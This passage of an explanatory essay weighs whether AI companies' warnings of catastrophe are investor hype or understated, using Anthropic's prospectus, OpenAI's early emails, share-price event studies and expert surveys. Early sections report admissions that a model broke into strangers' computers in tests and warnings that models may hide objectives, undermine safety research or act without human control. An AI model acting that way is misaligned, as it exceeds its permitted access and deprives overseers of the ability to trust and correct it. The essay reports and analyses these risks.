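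The Google+ ruling gives lawyers a reason to distinguish past events, which they must report as having happened, from future ones, which they can hedge about. The admissions about tests are therefore better evidence than the sentence on extinction. Anthropic would face lawsuits if it had invented those admissions, and it has little to gain from buyers learning that its product broke into strangers' computers.

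Anthropic says its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

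Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends on building the best frontier models, and that the models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop and validate safety measures. Mills saw this as the conflict critics had warned about, because public shareholders will want better models sooner. The company describes political threats to its business too. Nolan listed possible nationalisation and a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Anthropic warns that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers could delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. These warnings suggest that taking a stand on dangerous uses can hurt sales.

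### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI and worries that AI could cause human extinction, criticizes how the company describes risk in its filing. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering problems, and understates both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

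He is right about the grammar of the main sentence, and the gap between it and Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is large. His second complaint is less convincing. Few normal companies tell investors that their product may hide its objectives from them or escape their control. Anthropic also says in its own voice, without attributing the claim to unnamed others, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", which describes losing control of AI, though not extinction.

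There is also an innocent explanation for the passive voice. If a company said in a legal document that its product might well kill everyone, anyone who later sued over an accident could use that statement against it. Cautious lawyers would soften the wording whatever their client believed.

Both the hype claim and the downplaying claim predict that Anthropic would sound calmer in a prospectus than on a podcast. If the hype claim is right, the company exaggerates on the podcast and is more truthful in the prospectus, where lying carries a greater penalty. If the downplaying claim is right, the podcast is nearer the truth, and the company softened its message for people who were about to buy its shares. Knowing what staff believe in private would help to decide between the two claims. The staff who spoke to Mills in November were more alarmed than the prospectus suggests. They are not a random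 sample, but their account fits the downplaying claim better.

The opening pages of Anthropic's filing also count against the view that it sells shares by frightening people. In them, Anthropic presents its technology as immensely powerful by promising cures for major diseases, faster science and a transformation greater than electricity or the internet. It mentions extinction later, in the 90 pages of risks. If Anthropic's executives thought that warnings of extinction attracted capital, they passed up their best opportunity to use them, though the threat of lawsuits may have restrained them.

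### Self-improvement as a danger and a business plan

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Safety researchers have long feared it because people might be unable to keep up with the results. Investors in an AI company might hope for it, though, and Mowshowitz reads it as the core of Anthropic's business plan. On his reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

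Anthropic revised its warning on this subject twice before its share sale, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions. On 26 October the company warned that it "may not identify" a large acceleration in its development until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. On 10 November, eight days before it priced its shares (Ingram, 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*), Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". It also deleted a line saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

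The policy sets the threshold at a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the earlier rate. AI, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling. This allowed it to announce on 10 November that it had met the threshold, although its safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, had concluded that this particular model probably did not meet it.

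A prospectus advertises a company as well as disclosing its risks, so a sceptic might suspect a sales pitch, as IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) acknowledged. The suspicion is more reasonable for predictions of faster progress than for warnings of extinction, because buyers of the shares would pay for faster progress. Zinner found that Anthropic had not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge them. A statement about expectations is also hard to prove false in court.

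Evidence from outside reviewers points the other way. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a February report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this. In August Anthropic published a new report saying that AI progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Anthropic's public statement was true, but a reader would hardly have guessed that the number was so close to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

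Anthropic said it had removed details that could help other developers move faster. Removing them serves both commercial and safety purposes, and the public cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Twice, an outside reviewer thought the company's public reports sounded more reassuring than the evidence justified, whereas hype would have made the risks sound greater.

According to IT之家, Anthropic also said in the 2 November amendment that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight, even if this became technically possible. It said it was considering changing its policy to guarantee human control. This promise is hard to reconcile with the plan Mowshowitz describes. The company would lose little by keeping it while human researchers remain useful, but much more if a rival did better without them.

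### How the companies describe AI's part in their research

Anthropic had raised the subject publicly months earlier. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported on 5 June that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. That same week, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. If the hype claim is right, warnings should cluster around fundraising, and this one fits that pattern. But Anthropic raised money so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have fallen near some financial event.

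Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before, but calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much. Such self-reported estimates are unreliable. When Anthropic staff had talked in 2025 of AI writing 90 percent of their code, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that the real boost to engineers was less than twofold, since AI makes it easy to write large amounts of low-value code. The Decoder quoted Anthropic as saying it was "least certain about" whether anyone could solve alignment under full self-improvement.

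Google gave two different accounts of its AI progress within about seven weeks. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

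The two accounts may not contradict each other. The October report measured the overall rate of progress, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining why new models had been arriving so quickly, and the lab had released several models between the two accounts. But a regulator would find the first reassuring, and an investor comparing Google with Anthropic would prefer the second. OpenAI has been the most open of the three about its ambitions. In October 2025 Sam Altman set dates that outsiders can check, announcing the goal of having an AI system work as a research intern by September 2026 and as a full AI researcher by March 2028.

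### Who controls Anthropic and who owns it

Who can dismiss a company's managers partly determines whether commercial pressure changes what the company says or does. Ordinary shareholders cannot dismiss Anthropic's managers. Anthropic must balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce this balance, not the people an accident would harm.

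Anthropic has divided ownership and control among several classes of share. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes most of the directors through Class T shares, which carry no right to profits. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which gives them a majority of the vote on most other matters. Employees get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few questions.

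Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also doubts that it is designed to judge safety questions rather than general good governance. So although the trust can protect the founders from impatient investors, the public cannot rely on it to restrain the founders. The value of the founders' own shares depends on how the company does, and the arrangement works only if they continue to care about more than their shares. When the listing was first announced, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public purpose might lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

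Suppliers and lenders put pressure on Anthropic without needing a vote. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus showed $895.4 billion in commitments to pay for computing power. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. Anthropic can meet them only by growing very fast, whatever its trustees think about the pace of AI development.

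Some of the money goes to Google, which is both a rival and a part-owner of Anthropic. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat. Later that year, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes reporting by The Register that identified this reliance on competitors for computing power as a weakness of the business. Google's ties to Anthropic also complicate comparisons between companies, because Google earns money when Anthropic does well, even if Anthropic's models outperform Google's.

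### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit financed by donations. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of them with valuable shares at stake, threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

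In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation and removed the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 percent. The foundation appoints the company's directors. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. This is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

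Google DeepMind has less independence than either. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders spent years asking for a separate legal structure, partly so that no single company would control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary company |
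| Who chooses the directors | The trust elects a majority | The foundation | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders hold most of the votes |
| Duty on safety | Balance it against profit | Put the mission first on safety questions | No special duty |

Alphabet's annual reports contrast with Anthropic's prospectus. In its report for 2018, Alphabet warned that AI products could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges" that might hurt its brands and sales. Later reports added the risks of harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination, copyright infringement and cybersecurity problems. Alphabet did not mention extinction in its report for 2024, although Demis Hassabis had signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. One explanation is that a company with so much advertising revenue faces many financial risks more immediate than extinction.

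Alphabet told investors a lot about present harms and little about future catastrophe, the reverse of what the distraction claim predicts. Its shareholders have also asked mainly about the present. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that Alphabet report on the risk of its AI spreading misinformation, and Trillium Asset Management proposed giving a board committee formal responsibility for AI. Alphabet's board opposed both proposals, and both failed. Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled more than half the votes, so the proposals would have failed even if most other shareholders had backed them.

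### The founding emails of OpenAI

Lawyers vet every public filing, so private messages are a better place to look for motives. Cigarette companies' public defence failed partly because lawsuits forced them to release tens of millions of pages, in which executives privately accepted dangers they denied in public. The equivalent evidence that AI companies' warnings are hype would be an email in which an executive who warns of extinction calls the risk nonsense.

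The largest set of such records comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and helped fund. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying the organization's charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury in California found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise, but the case had already made many of their early messages public.

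Altman emailed Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a nonprofit structure in which the technology would belong to the world but staff would earn what they might at a successful startup, and said the project would support regulation. The short email shows fear of the technology, rivalry with Google and an interest in pay, all before there was a company or a product to advertise. Still, it may not have been candid, since Altman was looking for a backer and Musk had been warning about AI in public for a year.

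In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would run a for-profit version of the organization. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Brockman that Musk's terms could give him absolute control over a superhuman AI. He reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI to prevent such a dictatorship, which Musk feared Hassabis might create. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Sutskever had little reason to feign concern, since his message put a large source of funding at risk. The message is some of the best available evidence that at least one founder took the danger seriously.

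Brockman wrote his journal from the same period for himself, and Musk's lawyers later obtained it. In it he wondered what would take him to a billion dollars, and worried that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the journal out of context, and published longer passages. Even on the least flattering reading, the journal shows that Brockman wanted to be rich, but not that he thought the danger from AI was imaginary.

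### Page Hedley's account

A more direct link between danger and fundraising comes from Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in its early years. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published his account in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to Hedley, Brockman proposed in 2017 that OpenAI could raise money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, so that each would pay because it feared what the others might get. Hedley was appalled that people who considered the technology so destructive would discuss selling it this way. OpenAI dropped the idea after several employees talked of resigning. Brockman denied ever seriously considering an auction, and OpenAI described the discussions as early thinking about how to encourage countries to cooperate.

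If Hedley is right, somebody at a frontier AI company considered making money from fear of AI. But the plan would have worked only on governments that believed the technology was dangerous, and by Hedley's account his colleagues believed it too. He describes a willingness to profit from a real fear, which is a different fault from inventing one. Hedley later organised a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, and he was recalling events from nine years before.

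Neither the court record nor recollections like Hedley's can establish how common such thinking was. Musk's lawyers looked for evidence of a broken promise and OpenAI's lawyers for evidence that Musk had wanted control, so neither side had much reason to search for messages about whether extinction was good publicity. Former employees who talk to journalists tend to be those who left unhappy. Nearly all of this material concerns OpenAI before it had a product to sell. No lawsuit has yet made internal messages from Anthropic or Google DeepMind public in the same way, so the lack of an embarrassing email from either company is very weak evidence of what their executives write to each other.

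## How investors and share prices respond

Serazio's version of the hype claim requires only that investors pay more for a company when its leaders call its technology a threat to the human species, whatever those leaders believe. If he is right, the effect should be visible in what investors pay, even if no incriminating email is ever found.

### Anthropic's value as a private company

Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023, a week before Dario Amodei signed the Statement on AI Risk. Press reports valued the company at about $4 billion. Investors then valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion later in 2026. Its leaders warned of catastrophe throughout this period without driving investors away.

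It is harder to tell whether the warnings attracted investors, because revenue was also growing very fast. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Dividing the company's value by its revenue gives a crude check. In September 2025, investors valued the company at about 40 times that year's revenue. The $965 billion valuation was about 30 times annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. At the end of the first day of public trading, the company was valued at between 19 and 25 times annualized third-quarter revenue, depending on which shares are counted.

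That multiple fell, whereas it might have risen if louder warnings were adding a premium on top of growth. But it usually falls as a company gets bigger, because less growth lies ahead, so the fall doesn't rule out a modest premium.

### The share sale

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each before trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and briefly reached $114.99. They closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price, although the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Bhuiyan (2026) reported in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* that the closing price valued the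 company at $1.3 trillion.

Both sides can use these figures. Investors paid a record sum for shares in a company whose prospectus mentions existential risk, but *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's value was far below the $2 trillion analysts had first expected.

One sale cannot show whether warnings affect what investors will pay, because nobody knows what they would have paid for the same company, with the same revenue, if its leaders had not given warnings. The nearest comparison is SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June, but SpaceX also has a rocket business, and Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than Anthropic has existed. The timing was also poor, because US share indexes were at seven-month lows on worries about AI and Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before.

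### What investors say

Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Axios published *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), which included interviews with people who analyse or invest in technology companies. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. He said the question of whether a company might end civilisation did not come up in his meetings.

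Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, also said the focus was on revenue. But he came closest to endorsing the hype claim, saying of the attention to the odds of doom, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow." Peck draws from him the argument that companies and governments must buy AI to defend themselves against dangerous models, so spending that used to be optional becomes compulsory.

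His mechanism differs from Serazio's, in which buyers are merely impressed. His fits warnings about cyberattacks well, since a bank might pay for Claude to find holes in its software before a criminal with another model does. It fits warnings about extinction poorly, because subscribing to an AI that nobody controls doesn't protect a customer from it. So if he is right, companies have a stronger reason to talk up misuse than loss of control.

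The investor Paul Kedrosky said that investors were "all over the map". He said some feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's holdings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far more about operational or security failures than about the end of humanity. His model for an AI disaster was CrowdStrike, a security firm that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a flawed software update.

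These are the opinions of four people chosen by a reporter, and investors' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Sarma's indifference is still some evidence against the hype claim. A warning can raise a company's value only if some investors notice it, and if most of them never think about extinction, it has almost no effect on the share price.

### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moved around an event beyond what the wider market would predict. Eugene Fama and three colleagues made the method famous in 1969 with a paper on share splits. A researcher first takes a long run of ordinary trading days, often more than a hundred, and estimates how the share usually follows the market. The estimate has the form

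expected return = α + β × market return,

where α is the share's average drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. Its chief executive warns of extinction on a day when the market falls 1 percent, and the company's shares fall 0.5 percent. Based on the market's fall alone, the shares would have been expected to fall 1.5 percent, so the abnormal return is +1 percent, or $1 billion. By this measure the warning helped the share price, even though journalists would report that the shares fell after it.

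The warning might also have had no effect. Share prices move for many reasons, and if this company's abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2 percent, a 1 percent move is unremarkable. By the usual rule of thumb, a single day's abnormal return has to reach about 4 percent before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Averaging over many events reduces the noise, so with 16 separate warnings, an average effect of 1 percent would just be detectable.

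An event study measures the net effect of a warning on a company's share price. For the invented company whose warning was worth $2.5 billion overall, it would show a rise of 2.5 percent. That figure shows whether warning is profitable, but not how much of the gain came from hype and how much from capture. To separate the two, a researcher would also need to check whether the shares of smaller rivals fell.

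A bigger problem in this case is that share prices move only when investors learn something new. Amodei had been giving the same warning for years, so investors who heard it again in September 2026 learned little. If his earlier warnings had made Anthropic look more valuable, the price already reflected that.

### Two days in November

Anthropic's shares have been volatile since the listing. They fell by more than 10 percent on the second day, amid a wider sell-off of AI shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). On 23 November they fell again, while the Nasdaq 100 index rose by more than 5 percent (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*).

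The next day, Mills published her report on the fears of staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. That morning, Anthropic's shares fell 9 percent, below the $83 offer price, according to *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026). The Nasdaq 100 was down about 1.6 percent, so the simplest calculation, with β set at 1, gives an abnormal return of about −7 percent. This seems to support the downplaying claim.

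Anthropic's underperformance mostly disappears with a different benchmark. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell 8 percent the same morning, and Anthropic did only 1 percentage point worse. Moadel offered other explanations for the fall, including a new rival backed by Nvidia and a warning from a prominent analyst. The fall was well under way within half an hour of the market's opening.

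The opposite happened on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares jumped about 7 percent at the opening (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). They closed up 15.86 percent, while the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). The abnormal return is 14.4 percent with a β of 1, and about 13 percent with a β of 2.

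There are two problems with treating a gain of that size, after a company promises to slow down, as support for the hype claim. First, rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. If the rumours moved the price, investors were responding to an apparent breakthrough in a dangerous ability, not to a warning, though that would still support the idea that danger attracts investors. Second, the shares had already risen sharply before Amodei announced the delay. They gained 10.98 percent in the previous session, against 2.31 percent for the Nasdaq Composite, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

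Anthropic also had only five full days of returns before 30 November, far too few to estimate β or the normal level of noise. If the standard deviation of its abnormal returns is near 10 percent, a jump of 14 percent is not very unusual. At that level of noise, detecting an effect of 2.5 percent would require about 64 warnings.

That day's trading is evidence against a simple version of the downplaying claim, in which investors sell whenever a company puts safety ahead of speed. But the delay was only six weeks, and investors may have expected it to cost little.

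AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares touched a low of $73.85 in the week before the announcement, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports a high of $123.18 on 3 December. The price rose by two thirds in less than two weeks while the company's position on extinction hardly changed, so most of the rise must have had other causes.

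### The $100 billion mistake

Google's experience in February 2023 is a better guide to what investors punish. Under pressure from ChatGPT, it announced a chatbot called Bard and published an advertisement in which Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken such a picture in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares closed almost 8 percent lower, a loss of about $100 billion. The Nasdaq Composite fell less than 2 percent that day.

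The wrong answer about astronomy does not by itself explain the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value. Microsoft had demonstrated a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology on 7 February, and Google's presentation in Paris the next day disappointed people who had hoped for a strong reply. Investors were probably revising their view of who would dominate search, and the error was one more sign that Google was behind.

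Investors marked Alphabet down because it looked weak rather than dangerous. This supports one premise of the hype claim, that a company gains by seeming powerful, but a company can seem powerful in many ways without mentioning extinction. The episode also supports the downplaying claim, because a company that can lose $100 billion in market value after one visible mistake has a strong reason to hide others.

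### New models and new rivals

News of more capable AI raises some share prices. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used records from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to more than four hundred AI models. The records cover 380 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from January 2024 to April 2026. The economists built an index of AI use from the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users, then measured how closely each listed company's shares moved with it.

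They found that the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7 percent over the five days around the release of a new model from a frontier provider. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the difference to 0.9 percent and weakened the statistical evidence for it. Releases from other developers had a smaller effect. Over the whole period, the most exposed companies outperformed by about 0.6 percent a week, and about 0.34 percent in weeks without a frontier release.

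These companies' shares move with AI use, though some of the companies are in industries as far from AI as retail. Anthropic and OpenAI were not listed at the time, so the results do not measure how a release affected the company that made the model. OpenRouter also handles only about 2 percent of global AI use, much of it by software developers. Still, the study makes the hype claim look less necessary. A frontier company that wants to impress investors can release a better model, which they can test and whose sales they can count. A warning of extinction would help only if investors learned something from it about the technology's power that they could not learn from the models themselves.

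Competition matters too, as Taboga (2026) shows in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* by comparing two Chinese models. DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both were close to the best models of their day and had open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained model. But R1 undercut OpenAI by much more, at $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable reasoning model. Kimi K3 cost $15, half as much as its nearest OpenAI competitor.

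| Price change | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |
| Anthropic futures | no data | −1.8% |
| OpenAI futures | no data | −5.0% |

The market as a whole fell by the same amount each time, but different companies lost value. Taboga argues that investors took DeepSeek's low costs to mean that AI would need fewer chips. He argues that they saw Kimi K3 as one more supplier at existing prices, which hurt Zhipu AI and other Chinese laboratories most. He calls his figures descriptive and did not adjust them for general market movements, as a full event study would. Companies also reported earnings in both periods, and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran unsettled prices in July 2026.

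Safety researchers worry about releases like these because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. The pattern of losses fits a concern with costs and competitors, and nothing in it suggests that investors had this danger in mind. It also gives the capture claim some support on motive, since keeping out a strong new rival could be worth a lot to a company like Zhipu AI. Anthropic seems to have had less at stake. Futures contracts on its value, which traded on cryptocurrency exchanges before the listing, lost only 1.8 percent, although so few people trade such contracts that their prices are not very reliable.

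### News about AI risk

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) examines whether AI risks are "priced", meaning that investors demand a higher average return for holding shares exposed to them. Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and found 7,787 that mentioned both AI and risk. These articles grew from 0.31 percent to 7.7 percent of the newspaper's coverage over the decade.

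Shen used a statistical model to sort the articles into 18 recurring topics and kept the 14 that were clearly about AI risk. Shen then matched these topics to the seven kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Only four of the seven produced a usable daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Finally, Shen estimated how each company's shares responded to unexpected changes in each measure, and whether the more responsive shares earned higher returns.

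Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect. Buying the shares that responded most positively to such news and selling those that responded least positively earned about half a percent a month after adjustment for other influences, and the result held in all 30 versions of a second test. The measure peaked mainly when the newspaper reported on AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies. Shen therefore thinks that it tracks how clear the rules for AI are. If so, the result is not good evidence for the distraction claim, because investors may have been responding to policy rather than to a present harm. The study does not show whether frontier companies gain or lose from strict rules.

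The method also cannot show whether investors care about loss of control, which falls under AI system safety, one of the three kinds of risk for which the articles produced no usable measure. Investors may ignore it, or the *Journal* may have written too little about it as a separate subject for the method to detect.

### Why extinction may leave no trace in share prices

Even an investor who feared extinction might not sell AI shares because, as Peck puts it, "existential risk is hard to hedge." Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that everyone dies within ten years. Anthropic's shares would then be worthless, but so would government bonds, gold and cash. That risk therefore gives the investor no reason to swap one for another.

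Fear of extinction could appear in interest rates rather than share prices. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023, and concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect AI to kill everyone or make everyone rich in the near future. In 2025 Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term rates tended to fall after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Their analysis is that investors may have come to think such extreme outcomes less likely, or may have expected slower growth. Neither explanation implies that new models made investors more afraid of extinction.

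None of these studies measures share prices around safety warnings or votes on safety bills, which would be the most direct test of the hype and capture claims. A standard event study is not yet possible for the two companies that warn most, because Anthropic had traded for only 11 days by 4 December and OpenAI is not listed. Researchers could try one with Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, but they would have to choose dates carefully. For example, Nvidia's market value first passed $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, the day of the Statement on AI Risk, but the cause was a sales forecast from the week before.

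## Whether people with no stake in the companies say the same

One way to test whether money influences the warnings is to compare company executives with people who earn nothing from warning, such as university researchers and former employees. If executives warn of existential risk because they expect to profit from doing so, the researchers and former employees should be less worried than the executives. They should be at least as worried if the opposite claim is true and financial incentives lead companies to downplay the risk.

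Comparing researchers at AI companies with those outside doesn't isolate the effect of financial incentives, because people choose where to work partly by what they believe. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Some of those at companies said that "deep believers" often move there from academia. Researchers at a company staffed by believers would sound more alarmed than those at a university even if both groups were paid the same.

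Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered almost the same question about extinction that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The researchers' median answer was 5 percent, while the audience's median before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend an event about AI and extinction.

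People outside the companies have interests too. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that academics feared losing funding if they discussed runaway AI progress, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Independent safety researchers often rely on donors who fear AI. Insiders may also know more than outsiders. A former company researcher said that people inside had seen one argument after another against rapid progress turn out to be false.

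If company staff are more worried than outsiders, the reason could be money, self-selection or better information. But if people without a stake are about as worried, money cannot be the main source of the fear.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best-known poll of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports the main results of the 2024 round, which came out in 2026. The 1,580 respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Seventy-two percent wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

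Grace explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 round as an example and saying the others were very similar. Her team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid participants, and about 15 percent of those invited took part, or 2,778 researchers.

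In 2023 each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The broadest asked how likely future AI advances were to cause such an outcome at any time. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. A version limited to the next hundred years also had a median of 5 percent. The third asked only about cases where humans fail to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 percent. The broadest version already includes those cases, so they cannot be more likely, and the higher median shows that the researchers were guessing and that the wording affected their guesses.

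Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The "over half" figure for 2024 may therefore be only a small rise.

The most direct evidence on the influence of money is that in 2023 the median estimates of researchers in industry and in academia were both at least 5 percent. But "industry" includes many firms that have never warned of extinction, so the comparison does not isolate the staff of frontier companies.

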